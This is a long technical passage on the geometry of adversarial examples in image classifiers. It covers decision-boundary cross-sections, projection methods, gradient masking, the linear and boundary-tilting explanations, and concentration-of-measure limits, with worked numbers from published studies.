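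Ford and colleagues drew planes through three points: a test image, an error found by adding noise, and an error found by PGD. In their main examples for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, both errors belonged to the same connected region, whose border was close to a straight line. This fits the relation between noise errors and adversarial examples expected for a flat boundary. They also published a plane in which the two errors had different labels, so this pattern does not hold for every pair.

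#### Planes through three photographs

In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) examined the classifier's behaviour between natural images. They drew a plane through three photographs x₁, x₂ and x₃, using x₂ − x₁ and x₃ − x₁ as the plane's two directions. Their plots cover the triangle between the photographs and a small border around it. For comparison, they drew planes through CIFAR-10 images with shuffled pixels, which were nearly uniform, with few decision boundaries.

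One study used the same three photographs to compare seven network designs, training each design three times from different random starting weights. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over the image, produced similar maps. A simple fully connected network had much more fragmented regions. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, two designs that process an image as a set of patches, both had an "automobile" region that the convolutional networks lacked, although none of the photographs showed a car.

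To check these impressions, Somepalli and colleagues measured the share of grid points on which two networks agree. They used 500 sets of three photographs, with 2,500 points per set. The table gives the agreement between networks of the same design trained separately with stochastic gradient descent.

| Design | Accuracy on test images | Agreement between training runs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 95.30% | 83.74% |
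| VGG-19 (convolutional) | 93.13% | 80.92% |
| MLP-Mixer | 82.04% | 66.51% |
| Vision transformer | 75.49% | 75.13% |

A network trained twice therefore learns largely the same map, at least between photographs, and wider convolutional networks do so more consistently. The comparison between designs is harder to interpret because the transformer was small and made about five times as many errors as the ResNet, so some of the difference between their maps may come from accuracy. Accuracy doesn't explain every difference, though, since the transformer's maps were more repeatable than those of the more accurate MLP-Mixer.

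The same method revealed changes in the decision regions that accuracy alone would not explain. Somepalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths on data in which 20% of the labels were wrong. At a width of 10, where the network is barely large enough to fit most of the training data, the regions broke into many small pieces that differed from one training run to the next. At the standard width of 64, the regions were smooth again. The number of separate regions, averaged over 1,000 sets of photographs, peaked sharply near a width of 10.

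Planes through three photographs are much less useful for studying adversarial examples. Their axes run from one photograph to another and may have almost no component in the adversarial direction. The grid can also be too coarse. If two photographs are 10 units apart and a 50-by-50 grid covers 1.2 times that distance, neighbouring grid points are about 0.24 apart. Ford and colleagues found an error only 0.12 from one CIFAR-10 image, which such a grid could miss even if the plane contained it.

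Paiton and colleagues use planes spanned by two adversarial directions, which suit that purpose better because the boundary is close along both axes.

### Projections and exact slices

A projection arranges a collection of images on a flat map so that similar images tend to be close together. It can show hundreds of photographs at once, but distances on the map are not distances in image space.

*DeepView* (Schulz, Hinder and Hammer, 2019) introduced a projection method for classifiers. It measures how much the network's class probabilities change along the straight line between two images and combines this with the ordinary distance between them. UMAP, a standard projection method, then places the images on a two-dimensional map. To fill in the background, DeepView lays a grid over the map, converts each grid position back into an image by taking a weighted average of learned reference images,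 and classifies the result. This conversion can only be approximate because no continuous function can match a plane one-to-one with a space of 3,072 dimensions.

Schulz and colleagues tested the map with 300 CIFAR-10 images. The background colour matched the network's answer for 99.5% of the images used to fit the conversion and 83.3% of the others. An image's five nearest neighbours on the map predicted the network's answer 96.3% of the time when the map used the distance based on the network's outputs, but only 18.3% of the time when it used ordinary distance alone.

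On the DeepView map, an adversarial picture of a ship was in a small "car" area surrounded by "ship", which Schulz and colleagues compared to the "pockets" in earlier work. The map is weak evidence for pockets because its background is a curved sheet of blended images, and the car region could be large and continuous just off that sheet.

Projections work particularly poorly for very small adversarial changes. *Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs* (Steinberg and Munro, 2021) projected the 512 signals in a CIFAR-10 network's next-to-last layer. For each adversarial image, it checked whether the nearest unaltered image on the map belonged to the class the network had wrongly chosen. With UMAP, this was true for 99.5% of images from an iterated gradient attack with a fixed limit, but for only 34.7% from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest successful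 change. Principal component analysis, which keeps the two directions of greatest variation, scored 40.6% and 19.7%. Steinberg and Munro suspect that their score may not suit the Carlini–Wagner attack. An image barely across the boundary may have its nearest neighbours in its old class even before projection. In either case, a reader of the map would often misjudge which side of the boundary such an image is on.

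Cross-sections avoid these distortions but still depend on a grid. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) removed the grid for networks made of piecewise linear parts. The most common such part, the ReLU unit, passes on a positive signal unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so it is linear on either side of zero. The network therefore divides the plane into polygons. Inside each polygon, the scores are linear and any decision boundary is a straight segment.

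SplineCam finds these polygons layer by layer. It cuts the chosen part of the plane along the lines where first-layer units switch. Within each piece, it works out the linear function that feeds the second layer, cuts again where the second-layer units switch, and continues to the output. At the output, it solves for the points where two classes have equal scores. The result is exact up to rounding error, so it includes regions that a grid of sample points could miss. For VGG16, a network with 138 million parameters, SplineCam took about seven minutes to find 1,000 polygons. It does not apply directly to networks with smooth activation functions or to standard transformers, whose attention layers are not piecewise linear.

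Humayun and colleagues also found that the polygons' statistics varied little between randomly oriented slices, and suggested that a single slice might be enough to characterise them. The distance to the decision boundary, however, can differ greatly between a random slice and an adversarial one, so even an exact drawing of a random slice may not show how close the boundary is.

### How a picture can mislead

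Suppose the boundary is flat and 0.2 from a CIFAR-10 image. In a random plane through the image (m = 2), the √(n/m) rule gives a distance to the boundary of about 0.2 × √(3,072/2), or 7.8. A plot that reaches 2 units in each direction would show a single colour, and the image would look very safe. Trying another random plane would not help, because the chance that it meets the boundary within 2 units of the image is (1 − 0.2²/2²)^1,535, or about one in five million.

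The next table gives the apparent distance to the same boundary in several planes. The noise errors come from noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per colour value, and both lie just past the boundary.

| Plane through the image | Apparent boundary distance |
|---|---|
| Contains the shortest path to the boundary | 0.2 |
| One axis is 60° off the shortest path, the other is perpendicular to that path | 0.4 |
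| Contains two errors found with random noise | about 3.9 |
| Two random directions | about 7.8 |

The third case is misleading because the plane does contain errors. Each is about 5.5 from the image, and they lie in nearly perpendicular directions because they come from random noise. The boundary is the line through the two errors, so its closest point is 5.5/√2, or about 3.9, from the image. In a real example published by Ford and colleagues, PGD found an error 0.12 from a CIFAR-10 image, but in a plane through the image and two noise errors, the boundary did not appear to come close to the image.

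A cross-section can also make a connected region look like separate islands. If a plane cuts through a ring, it can show two separate discs, although the ring is a single piece. Two patches of "frog" in a picture may likewise join outside the plane. But if two points are connected within the picture, they are also connected in image space, unless the grid missed a gap between them.

Differences in axis scale also make plots hard to compare. *DeepAdversaries* notes that church window plots often rescale each axis to run from −1 to 1 for the particular image, so a boundary halfway along the axis could be 0.1 away in one plot and 3 away in another. The two axes of a single plot can use different units. One step of 1/255 in every colour value has an l2 length of 0.22 on CIFAR-10, and if the other axis has steps of length 1, a circle in image space becomes a long ellipse on the page. The frame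 determines how much of the boundary is visible. *Model X-ray* (2024), which looks for hidden backdoors in networks, enlarged the range setting of Somepalli and colleagues' plots from 1 to 5 to show more of the boundary. In one of SplineCam's series of pictures of a network during training, the boundary moved out of the frame, which shows only that it was no longer in that part of the plane.

Some points in the plane are not valid images because their colour values are below 0 or above 1. An MNIST digit has a black background, so the first step in almost any random direction makes some pixel values negative. Paiton and colleagues shade such areas. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* instead clips the values to the permitted range, which makes every point a valid image but means that the points no longer lie on a flat plane. For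 an all-black image, clipping cancels about half of the pixel changes in a random direction, so a point drawn 5 units away is actually about 3.5 units away. In a plane through three photographs, every point inside the triangle they form is valid, but points outside it may not be.

The choice of image can matter as much as the choice of plane. Ding and colleagues found that margins vary widely between images even after adversarial training, so someone could make the same network look fragile or robust by choosing a different image, even if every cross-section is drawn correctly.

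#### Masked gradients

Church window plots rely on the gradient to find the adversarial direction, but some defences make the gradient useless without moving the boundary, which is called gradient masking. Gradient masking explains why the broken defences that Ford and colleagues tested with noise had appeared to work. Ford and colleagues credit Athalye, Carlini and Wagner with exposing it in 2018.

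Bit-depth reduction, one of those defences, rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. Between the steps, a small change to the image doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero. An axis computed from rounding errors or leftover noise is little better than a random one. In the example above, using such an axis could move the apparent boundary from 0.2 to nearly 8 and make the defence look very effective.

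Even without such rounding, loss plots can be misleading, because a smooth loss surface is poor evidence of robustness. If a network scores the correct class 4 points above nine other classes with equal scores, multiplying all its scores by ten reduces the loss from 0.15 to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. The loss surface around the image becomes almost perfectly flat, but the decision boundary doesn't move.

### Checks for using a cross-section as evidence

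A cross-section can show that the boundary is close, because any valid image in it with the wrong label puts an upper limit on the boundary distance. Even a large area of one colour cannot show that the boundary is far away, because a closer part may lie in a direction outside the plane. A picture offered as evidence of robustness should therefore include the closest adversarial example that strong attacks have found, with its distance. If the robust network's picture is still one colour out to some radius, the plane at least includes the most dangerous known direction.

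The plot should also show scale. Ford and colleagues draw a circle at the typical length of the noise and, in their ImageNet example, outline the part of the plane within 8/255 of the image in the l-infinity norm, so a reader can see whether the plot covers the relevant distances. Redrawing the plot with half the grid spacing is an easy way to check whether small regions are missing.

A fair comparison of two networks needs a separate plane for each, built from attacks on that network, with both planes drawn at the same scale. An adversarial direction for one network may have little effect on the other, so using an axis from attacks on a standard network in both pictures biases the comparison towards the robust network.

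If a defence may have masked the gradients, the axis should come from a method that does not use them. One such method, which needs only the network's predictions, is to average many errors found by adding noise to the same image, as Ford and colleagues did. Averaging cancels most of the random parts of the noise and keeps the part that points towards the boundary. Their average was still misclassified at a distance of only 0.33 from the image, whereas a typical single noise pattern had a length of about 2.8. Every grid point must also pass through the complete defence, including any rounding or compression, or the drawing will show the boundary of a different classifier.

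A general claim needs evidence from more than one image and more than one trained network. Somepalli and colleagues set a good example by using an agreement score over 500 sets of photographs to test what their few published maps suggest. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) accounts for variation between training runs by averaging its cross-sections of a small artificial problem over 20 retrained networks. Colours fade where the networks disagree, so a feature that only one training run produced almost disappears.

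## The linear argument and boundary tilting

A flat boundary explains why adversarial changes are so much shorter than the noise that causes errors, but not why the boundary is so close to the data. The linear explanation is that small changes to thousands of colour values add up, while the boundary tilting explanation attributes the closeness to the angle at which the boundary passes the data.

### How small changes add up

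Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from the limited precision of digital images. A sensible classifier should ignore changes smaller than one brightness step. But as with the l-infinity distance to a flat boundary, shifting every colour value by a small amount ε, up or down to match the sign of its weight, raises a linear score w·x by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the rise is

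εmn.

The l-infinity norm of this change is ε regardless of the number of inputs, n, but its effect on the score grows with n. With ε = 8/255 and an average absolute weight of 0.01, the score rises by about 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 image and by 47 for an ImageNet image. If the signs of the changes were random, most of the effects would cancel, and with weights of equal size the typical shift for a CIFAR-10 image would be only 0.017.

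Goodfellow and colleagues compared this to "accidental steganography". Steganography is hiding a message in an innocent-looking picture. A linear classifier responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even if everything else in the picture is far stronger.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the linear argument to apply. Engineers prefer parts such as ReLUs because nearly linear behaviour makes training easier. If a network is nearly linear around an image, its gradient there should predict the scores some distance away, and a single step should be enough to fool it. The fast gradient sign method takes that step, changing every colour value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The table gives the results. Confidence is the average probability that the classifier assigned to its wrong answers.

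| Classifier | Test | ε | Error rate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Radial basis function (RBF) network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Maxout networks are piecewise linear, like ReLU networks. The RBF network is strongly non-linear because each of its units responds only to images close to a stored pattern. It still misclassified more than half of the altered digits, but with almost no confidence. People can easily see the MNIST changes, which alter each of the 784 pixels by 0.25 and so have an l2 length of 7.

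Goodfellow and colleagues shifted an image of one digit along its adversarial direction by varying amounts, ε, and plotted a maxout network's scores for the ten classes. The scores were piecewise linear in ε, and the network misclassified the image over a wide range of ε. Along that line, at least, the misclassified images formed a continuous stretch rather than scattered pockets.

The linear explanation also suggests why one adversarial example often fools several networks. If each network resembles the linear classifier for the same task, their weights will be similar and the same direction will work against all of them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the softmax classifier and the RBF network on adversarial digits made for a maxout network. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they predicted the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the RBF and maxout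 networks, the figure was 54.3%. The softmax classifier's higher agreement suggests a shared linear component, although even 54.3% is far above the 11% expected from random guesses among nine wrong digits.

### Enlarged digits and half-noise images

Tanay and Griffin objected that the size of the shift means little by itself, because the shift has to outweigh the original score, w·x, to change the classification. That score also grows in proportion to n if weights and pixels keep their typical values.

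They tested this with linear classifiers that separate 3s from 7s. They enlarged the MNIST digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side by interpolation, and added random noise of up to 0.05 to every pixel in both versions. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Causing 99% of the test digits to be misclassified took a change of l2 length 4.6 for the small digits and about 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly over the image, these changes are 0.164 and 0.155 per pixel. The change was therefore no less visible in the large images, even though they had 51 times as many pixels.

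The result depends on what the extra pixels contain. In an enlarged digit, neighbouring pixels carry the same information, so their contributions to the score add up just as the adversarial changes do. If the contributions had unrelated signs, they would partly cancel and the score would grow only with √n, so the adversarial shift would outgrow it by a factor of √n.

Tanay and Griffin also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images per class gave the left half weights near zero and the right half equal weights. The shortest path from a black-sided image to the boundary turns the whole right half mid-grey, a change of l2 length 0.5 × √5,000, or about 35. Moving the same distance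 again turns that half white, which makes the image a genuine member of the other class. Tanay and Griffin admit that the problem is very artificial, but it has 10,000 inputs and a perfectly linear classifier, so high dimension and linearity cannot be sufficient for adversarial examples.

They also doubted that linear classifiers on MNIST tell us much about deep networks. The change that makes a linear classifier label a 3 as a 7 is plainly visible and looks roughly like the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. The changes that fool GoogLeNet on ImageNet are nearly invisible and look like fine-grained noise.

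### How a boundary tilts

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation begins with the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to whichever of two classes has the closer mean image. Its boundary is halfway between the two means, at right angles to the line joining them. The deviation angle of any other linear classifier is the angle between its weight vector and that line.

In a two-dimensional example, each image x is a pair of numbers. The class means are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Every image has the same first coordinate as its class mean and a second coordinate between −0.05 and 0.05. The classifier assigns a class by the sign of w·x.

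| Weights | Deviation angle | Accuracy | Distance from a class mean to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0° | 100% | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 45° | 100% | 0.71 |
| (1, 10) | 84.3° | 100% | 0.10 |

With weights (1, 10), the second coordinate can change the score by at most 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, while the first contributes 1 or −1, so the sign of the score is always right. But the weights have length √101, so the boundary is only 1/√101 ≈ 0.10 from each mean. The nearest boundary point to (1, 0) is about (0.99, −0.10). Moving there barely changes the first coordinate, which distinguishes the classes, but takes the second about twice as far from zero as in any real image, so the adversarial change is almost entirely off-manifold.

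The thinner the data are in one direction, the further the boundary can tilt without causing errors. In this example, accuracy stays perfect until the second weight reaches 20, when the boundary is about 0.05 from the means. If the second coordinate varied by only 0.005, the boundary could come ten times closer without any errors. Tilting doesn't require many dimensions, though image space has far more thin directions than a plane does.

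To measure the effect, Tanay and Griffin reflect a class mean i in the boundary. This gives the nearest image with the opposite score, m(i). If j is the mean of the other class, the adversarial strength is

arctan( ‖j − m(i)‖ / ‖i − m(i)‖ ).

The strength is 0° when the reflection lands on the other class's mean and approaches 90° when the reflection hardly moves the image. In the example with weights (1, 10), the reflection of (1, 0) is about (0.98, −0.20). This point is 1.99 from the other class's mean and 0.199 from its own, so the strength is arctan(1.99/0.199), or 84.3°. The strength equals the deviation angle whenever the boundary passes midway between the means.

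Boundary tilting can also occur when the data vary slightly along the thin direction. Tanay and Griffin consider data that follow a bell curve in each direction, with a variance of one millionth along the thin direction and 1 along the other. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the classification of only 0.2% of images, so test accuracy would barely change. The same tilt reduces the distance from a class mean to the boundary by 84%, because that distance is proportional to the cosine of the angle.

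### The tilting plane

For a linear classifier, a single two-dimensional plot can show all of this exactly. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (Tanay and Griffin, 2018) uses the plane that contains the classifier's weights w and the direction e from one class mean to the other. The horizontal axis is e and the vertical axis is the part of w perpendicular to e, both scaled to length one. In the two-number example, these are the original axes.

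They then project every image orthogonally onto this plane. The score w·x depends only on the image's position along w, and w is in the plane, so the projection leaves every score unchanged. The boundary appears as a straight line, and each point's distance from it is the image's true distance from the boundary. The shortest path to the boundary is also visible, because it runs parallel to w. The only distortion is that two images may appear closer together than they are, since they can also differ in directions outside the plane.

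The same plane gives a formula for the average distance from the images in the two classes to the boundary, counting distances for misclassified images as negative. If the classes are equally large, this average is ½‖j − i‖ cos θ, where θ is the deviation angle. The nearest-centroid direction therefore maximises the average distance, and any tilt away from it reduces the average.

### What makes a linear boundary tilt

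Tanay and Griffin attribute boundary tilting to overfitting, in which the boundary tilts to fit a few awkward training images. They tested this with support vector machines (SVMs), linear classifiers trained with a penalty for images on the wrong side of the boundary or too near it. Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights.

Regularisation affects the angle because a linear score is the length of the weight vector times the distance to the boundary. If the weight vector is long, even images near the boundary get large scores, and only misclassified images contribute to the loss, so training adjusts the boundary only to reduce those errors. If it is short, every image contributes, and training lowers the loss by increasing the average distance from the boundary. This turns the weight vector towards the nearest-centroid direction.

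The table shows the angles that Tanay and Griffin measured in 2016. The last column uses the cosine formula to compare the average boundary distance with the largest possible one.

| Problem and training | Deviation angle | Share of largest average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Half-noise images, 5% replaced by pure noise, regularised | 2.9° | 99.9% |
| Same images, no regularisation | 87° | 5% |
| MNIST 3s and 7s, strongest regularisation | 4.3° | 99.7% |
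| MNIST 3s and 7s, weakest regularisation | 83° | 13% |

Without regularisation, the SVM classified every pure-noise training image "correctly" by finding a direction that happened to separate them. It now had strong adversarial examples on a problem that previously had none. The changes to the images were faint and noisy, like those for GoogLeNet, even though the classifier was still linear.

On MNIST, test error was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation. As regularisation weakened, the weights first turned towards directions in which digits vary a lot, which improved accuracy, and then towards directions in which digits barely vary, which helped only on training images. The weights never turned towards directions with no variation, since these cannot help fit the data.

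However, accuracy does not reliably show whether a boundary is tilted. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled each pixel to have the same variance before training, the test error was 1.2%, slightly lower than with the original pixels, but the deviation angle was about 86°. With whitening, which rescales the principal axes of the data in the same way, the error was 1.5% and the angle rounded to 90°, with an adversarial example only about 10⁻¹⁸ from the original digit. In both cases, they chose the regularisation that performed best. Rescaling magnifies the directions in which the data vary little, so modest weights in the new coordinates become very large in the original ones.

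### What changes in a deep network

A linear classifier has the same gradient at every image, so one plane can show every image's distance to the boundary. A deep network's gradient varies between images, so each image would need its own tilting plane, and even in that plane the boundary may bend. Projecting an image onto the plane removes the part of the image outside it, which can change the network's scores, so the picture must be a cross-section. With more than two classes, there are also several boundaries.

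Tanay and Griffin suggested in 2016 that deep networks suffer from a non-linear form of tilting, also caused by overfitting. Their main evidence was that adversarial changes look similar in deep networks and linear classifiers. They later trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST with two levels of weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step. Compared with weak decay, strong decay lowered the test error from 1.6% to 1.2% and made the adversarial changes larger and more meaningful to people. But Tanay and Griffin found that weight decay helped less as networks became more non-linear. Goodfellow and colleagues had found no benefit from a related penalty in maxout networks. A strong penalty left more than 5% error on the training set, and weaker ones did not regularise the network.

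Adversarial examples can transfer between networks trained on entirely separate sets of images, which is hard to explain by overfitting. If two networks' boundaries each tilt to fit chance features of their own training set, they should tilt in different directions, unless the sets share something that tilts both boundaries the same way.

*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt along thin directions. The gradient is roughly perpendicular to the boundary, so adversarial changes would stay closer to the data manifold if the boundary were not tilted. In the paper's experiments, training against stronger attacks reduced the distance between adversarial examples and their projections onto an estimated manifold. This result fits boundary tilting, but it also fits other accounts in which standard boundaries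 run close along the data, such as the dimpled manifold model.

### Testing whether networks are too linear

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, directly tested the linear explanation's basic assumption. Their method, ExactLine, finds every point on a line through image space where a piecewise linear network switches from one linear function to another, much as SplineCam does on a plane. If the network were linear between an image and its adversarial example, ExactLine would find no such points between them.

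For a standard MNIST network, the line from an image towards an example made with the fast gradient sign method contained many linear pieces, typically 1.36 times as many per unit of length as a line in a random direction. These pieces could still have nearly the same slope, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the image with the gradients farther along the line. The average error was above 250%. They concluded that the linearity assumption is false.

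The gradient comparison rules out strict linearity, but it does not rule out the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, which requires only that the slope along the adversarial line stay roughly constant. If the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (1, 2.5), it has changed by 250% of its original length, yet the slope along the first axis is the same. Large changes in the gradient are therefore compatible with the nearly straight score plots from 2014.

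Robust networks were more linear, which is a more serious problem for the idea that networks are "too linear". Networks trained with PGD, or with DiffAI, which trains on computed bounds instead of attacks, had up to five times fewer linear pieces for the same change in the image.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, instead tried to vary linearity by training fully connected MNIST networks with different amounts of weight decay. They then attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method. The accuracy curves crossed repeatedly as ε grew, so Li and colleagues could not attribute the loss of accuracy to linearity. The confidence curves were clearly separated, which they took as evidence that linearity makes wrong answers more confident. But weight decay is a poor way to vary linearity, because halving all the weights of a linear classifier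 makes its scores less extreme without making it any less linear.

### Steepness and image size

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, defended a corrected version of the linear argument. They pointed out that weights normally shrink as the number of inputs n grows. Before training, engineers draw a unit's weights at random with a variance proportional to 1/n, which keeps its output about the same size as n grows. The average size m of a weight is then proportional to 1/√n, so εmn is proportional to ε√n. Enlarging an image from 32 to 256 pixels a side multiplies n by 64 but the effect of the attack by only 8.

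Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that this growth with √n holds for a wide class of ReLU networks before training, largely regardless of their design. The proof does not cover trained networks, so they enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained similar networks at each size. Accuracy was the same at every size, but the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient's components grew in proportion to √n, and vulnerability rose with it. Stronger adversarial training weakened the effect and eventually removed it, at about the point where ordinary accuracy began to fall.

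They also found that the average size of the gradient almost completely determined how vulnerable a network was, regardless of the training method. Penalising large gradients gave the same balance of accuracy and vulnerability as adversarial training with PGD. These results are strong, but the changes tested were very small. The attacks in this comparison changed each colour value by at most 0.5% of its range, or 1.3 brightness steps, and those in the image-size experiment by only a fifth of a step. A first-order estimate is much more likely to be accurate at that scale than at the usual 8/255.

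Together with the finding that robust networks are more linear, this suggests that steepness causes the vulnerability. A linear classifier is robust if its score changes slowly with the input compared with its score margins, as in the half-noise problem.

The CIFAR-10 result seems to contradict the enlarged digits, where size made no difference, and researchers were still testing the effect of resolution in 2026. Tilting might reconcile the two results. Suppose an enlarged image contains two copies of the same pixel. Weights of 0.6 and −0.5 on the copies give every training image the same score as weights of 0.05 and 0.05. But an attacker who shifts the copies in opposite directions by ε changes the score by 1.1ε with the first pair of weights, while the most damaging shift of the same size changes it by only 0.1ε with the second. An SVM builds its weights out of training images, so it gives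 exact copies equal weights. A network starts with random weights, and ordinary training of a linear layer never corrects the difference between weights on exact copies. The network would then start with a tilt along directions in which the data do not vary, and larger images would have more of these directions. Weight decay or adversarial training could remove this tilt, which would fit the disappearance of the size effect under strong adversarial training.

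## Concentration of measure and image resolution

In the linear and tilting explanations, the boundary is close to the data because of the weights a network learns. Concentration of measure is a proposed reason that does not depend on the network. In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all points lie close to any set of substantial size. If this holds for images, even a small region of errors could be close to almost every image.

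### Distances on a high-dimensional sphere

Let μ(A) be the share of all points that belong to a set A, and let A_ε contain A and every point within a distance ε of it. The concentration function is

α(ε) = the largest possible value of 1 − μ(A_ε), over all sets A with μ(A) ≥ 1/2.

α(ε) is the largest share of points that can lie farther than ε from a set containing at least half of all points. A space is concentrated if α(ε) falls quickly as ε grows.

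The standard example is the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, with distances measured along the surface. A theorem called the isoperimetric inequality shows that, among sets covering half the sphere, a half-sphere leaves the most points far away. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use the bound

α(ε) ≤ √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

In three dimensions, the northern hemisphere and the points within 0.1 of it make up 55% of the sphere. In 500 dimensions they make up at least 94.8%, and in 3,072 dimensions less than one seven-millionth of the sphere lies outside this region.

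Nearly all points on a high-dimensional sphere lie in a narrow band around the equator, whichever direction we choose as north. The squared coordinates of a point on the unit sphere add up to 1, so in 500 dimensions a typical coordinate is only about 1/√500, or 0.045.

A region of errors can be much smaller than half the sphere and still be close to most points. Suppose a classifier's errors fill a round cap at the north pole that covers 1% of the sphere. This shape keeps the errors as far from the other points as possible, on average. In three dimensions, the edge of the cap is at a height of 0.98, close to the pole. In 500 dimensions, so few points are near the pole that the cap must reach down to a height of 2.33/√500, or 0.10, to contain 1% of them. A typical point near the equator is then only about 0.10 from an error.

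Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used this to derive a limit that applies to every classifier. If the error rate is μ, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. In the example, doubling the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 would require cutting the error rate from 1% to less than two in a million.

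### The concentric spheres experiment

Gilmer and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem whose two classes are concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere.

They then searched for errors with a version of PGD that puts the point back on its own sphere after every step, so every point it reaches is a genuine member of its class. They still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Adversarial examples can therefore lie on the data manifold, at least in this problem. In fewer than 100 dimensions, they found no errors with this attack.

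Cross-sections of the network show how it could pass such a large test. A plane through the centre cuts the two spheres in two circles. In a random plane, the decision boundary was close to the ideal circle midway between them. In a plane containing one adversarial direction, the boundary was badly distorted, and the network assigned some points more than 2 units from the centre to the inner sphere. In a plane spanned by two adversarial directions, the network misclassified the whole outer circle. Random test points never came near this circle because it is such a tiny part of a 500-dimensional sphere.

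#### An ellipsoid with most of its axes wrong

A simpler network let Gilmer and colleagues write down the boundary exactly. Its hidden units square their inputs, so after a suitable rotation of the coordinates, the boundary is the ellipsoid

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1.

The network assigns a point to the inner sphere if the sum is below 1. It classifies every point correctly only if every coefficient is between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. A coefficient above 1 means the ellipsoid cuts into the inner sphere along that axis, and one below 0.59 means it sticks out through the outer sphere.

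When trained on 50 million points, this network found a perfect solution. When trained on one million, it again made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its coefficients were outside the permitted range. (Gilmer and colleagues give the number as 325 in one place and 394 in another.)

The network can be so accurate because a random point's length is spread over all 500 axes, so the errors in the coefficients cancel. Suppose half the coefficients are 0.4 and the other half are 1.2, so that every one is wrong. For a random point on the inner sphere, the sum is close to the average coefficient, 0.8, with a typical deviation of 0.025, and for one on the outer sphere it is close to 1.35. The error rate is far below one in a billion. But a point on the inner sphere that lies along an axis with coefficient 1.2 has a sum of 1.2, and the network misclassifies it.

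Ordinary training can create this problem. Gilmer and colleagues started one network with all its coefficients correct. Further training lowered the average loss but distorted the ellipsoid, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again.

#### What the limit does and does not rule out

Gilmer and colleagues also measured the average distance to the nearest error in 60 networks of three designs. At every error rate they could measure, this distance was close to the theoretical maximum, so the errors were not unusually close for networks with those error rates.

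However, the limit applies only to classifiers that make errors. A rule that classifies points by whether they are more than 1.15 from the centre makes none, and no change shorter than 0.15 alters its answer. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs another robust classifier for this problem from the distances between points. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, while a point on the outer sphere is farther than that from nearly all other points. Concentration therefore explains why rare errors are close to most points in this problem, but not why the network makes errors.

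The limit also does not transfer directly to images. Gilmer and colleagues found a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) that contained 1% of MNIST digits and lay an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. A network could therefore have errors about five times farther away without being more accurate. Digits vary much more in some directions than in others, so a region of errors far out along one of those directions can be far from most digits.

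### Limits for every classifier

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to every concentrated space. Their theorem has two steps:

1. If the error rate is greater than α(b₁), more than half of all points are within b₁ of an error.
2. If α(b₂) is at most γ, at least 1 − γ of all points are within b₁ + b₂ of an error.

The first step follows by contradiction. If at least half of all points were farther than b₁ from every error, then every error would be farther than b₁ from that half. By the definition of α, at most a share α(b₁) of the space can be that far away, but the errors make up more than α(b₁). The second step applies the definition again to the points within b₁ of an error, which make up at least half of the space. On the 500-dimensional sphere, α(0.13) is just under 1%, so for any classifier with a 1% error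 rate, 99% of points are within 0.26 of an error.

In many concentrated spaces, the necessary change shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if typical points have length 1. But when colour values run from 0 to 1, an image's l2 length grows with √n. The same result then means the necessary change keeps a constant l2 length as n grows, while its average effect on each colour value shrinks.

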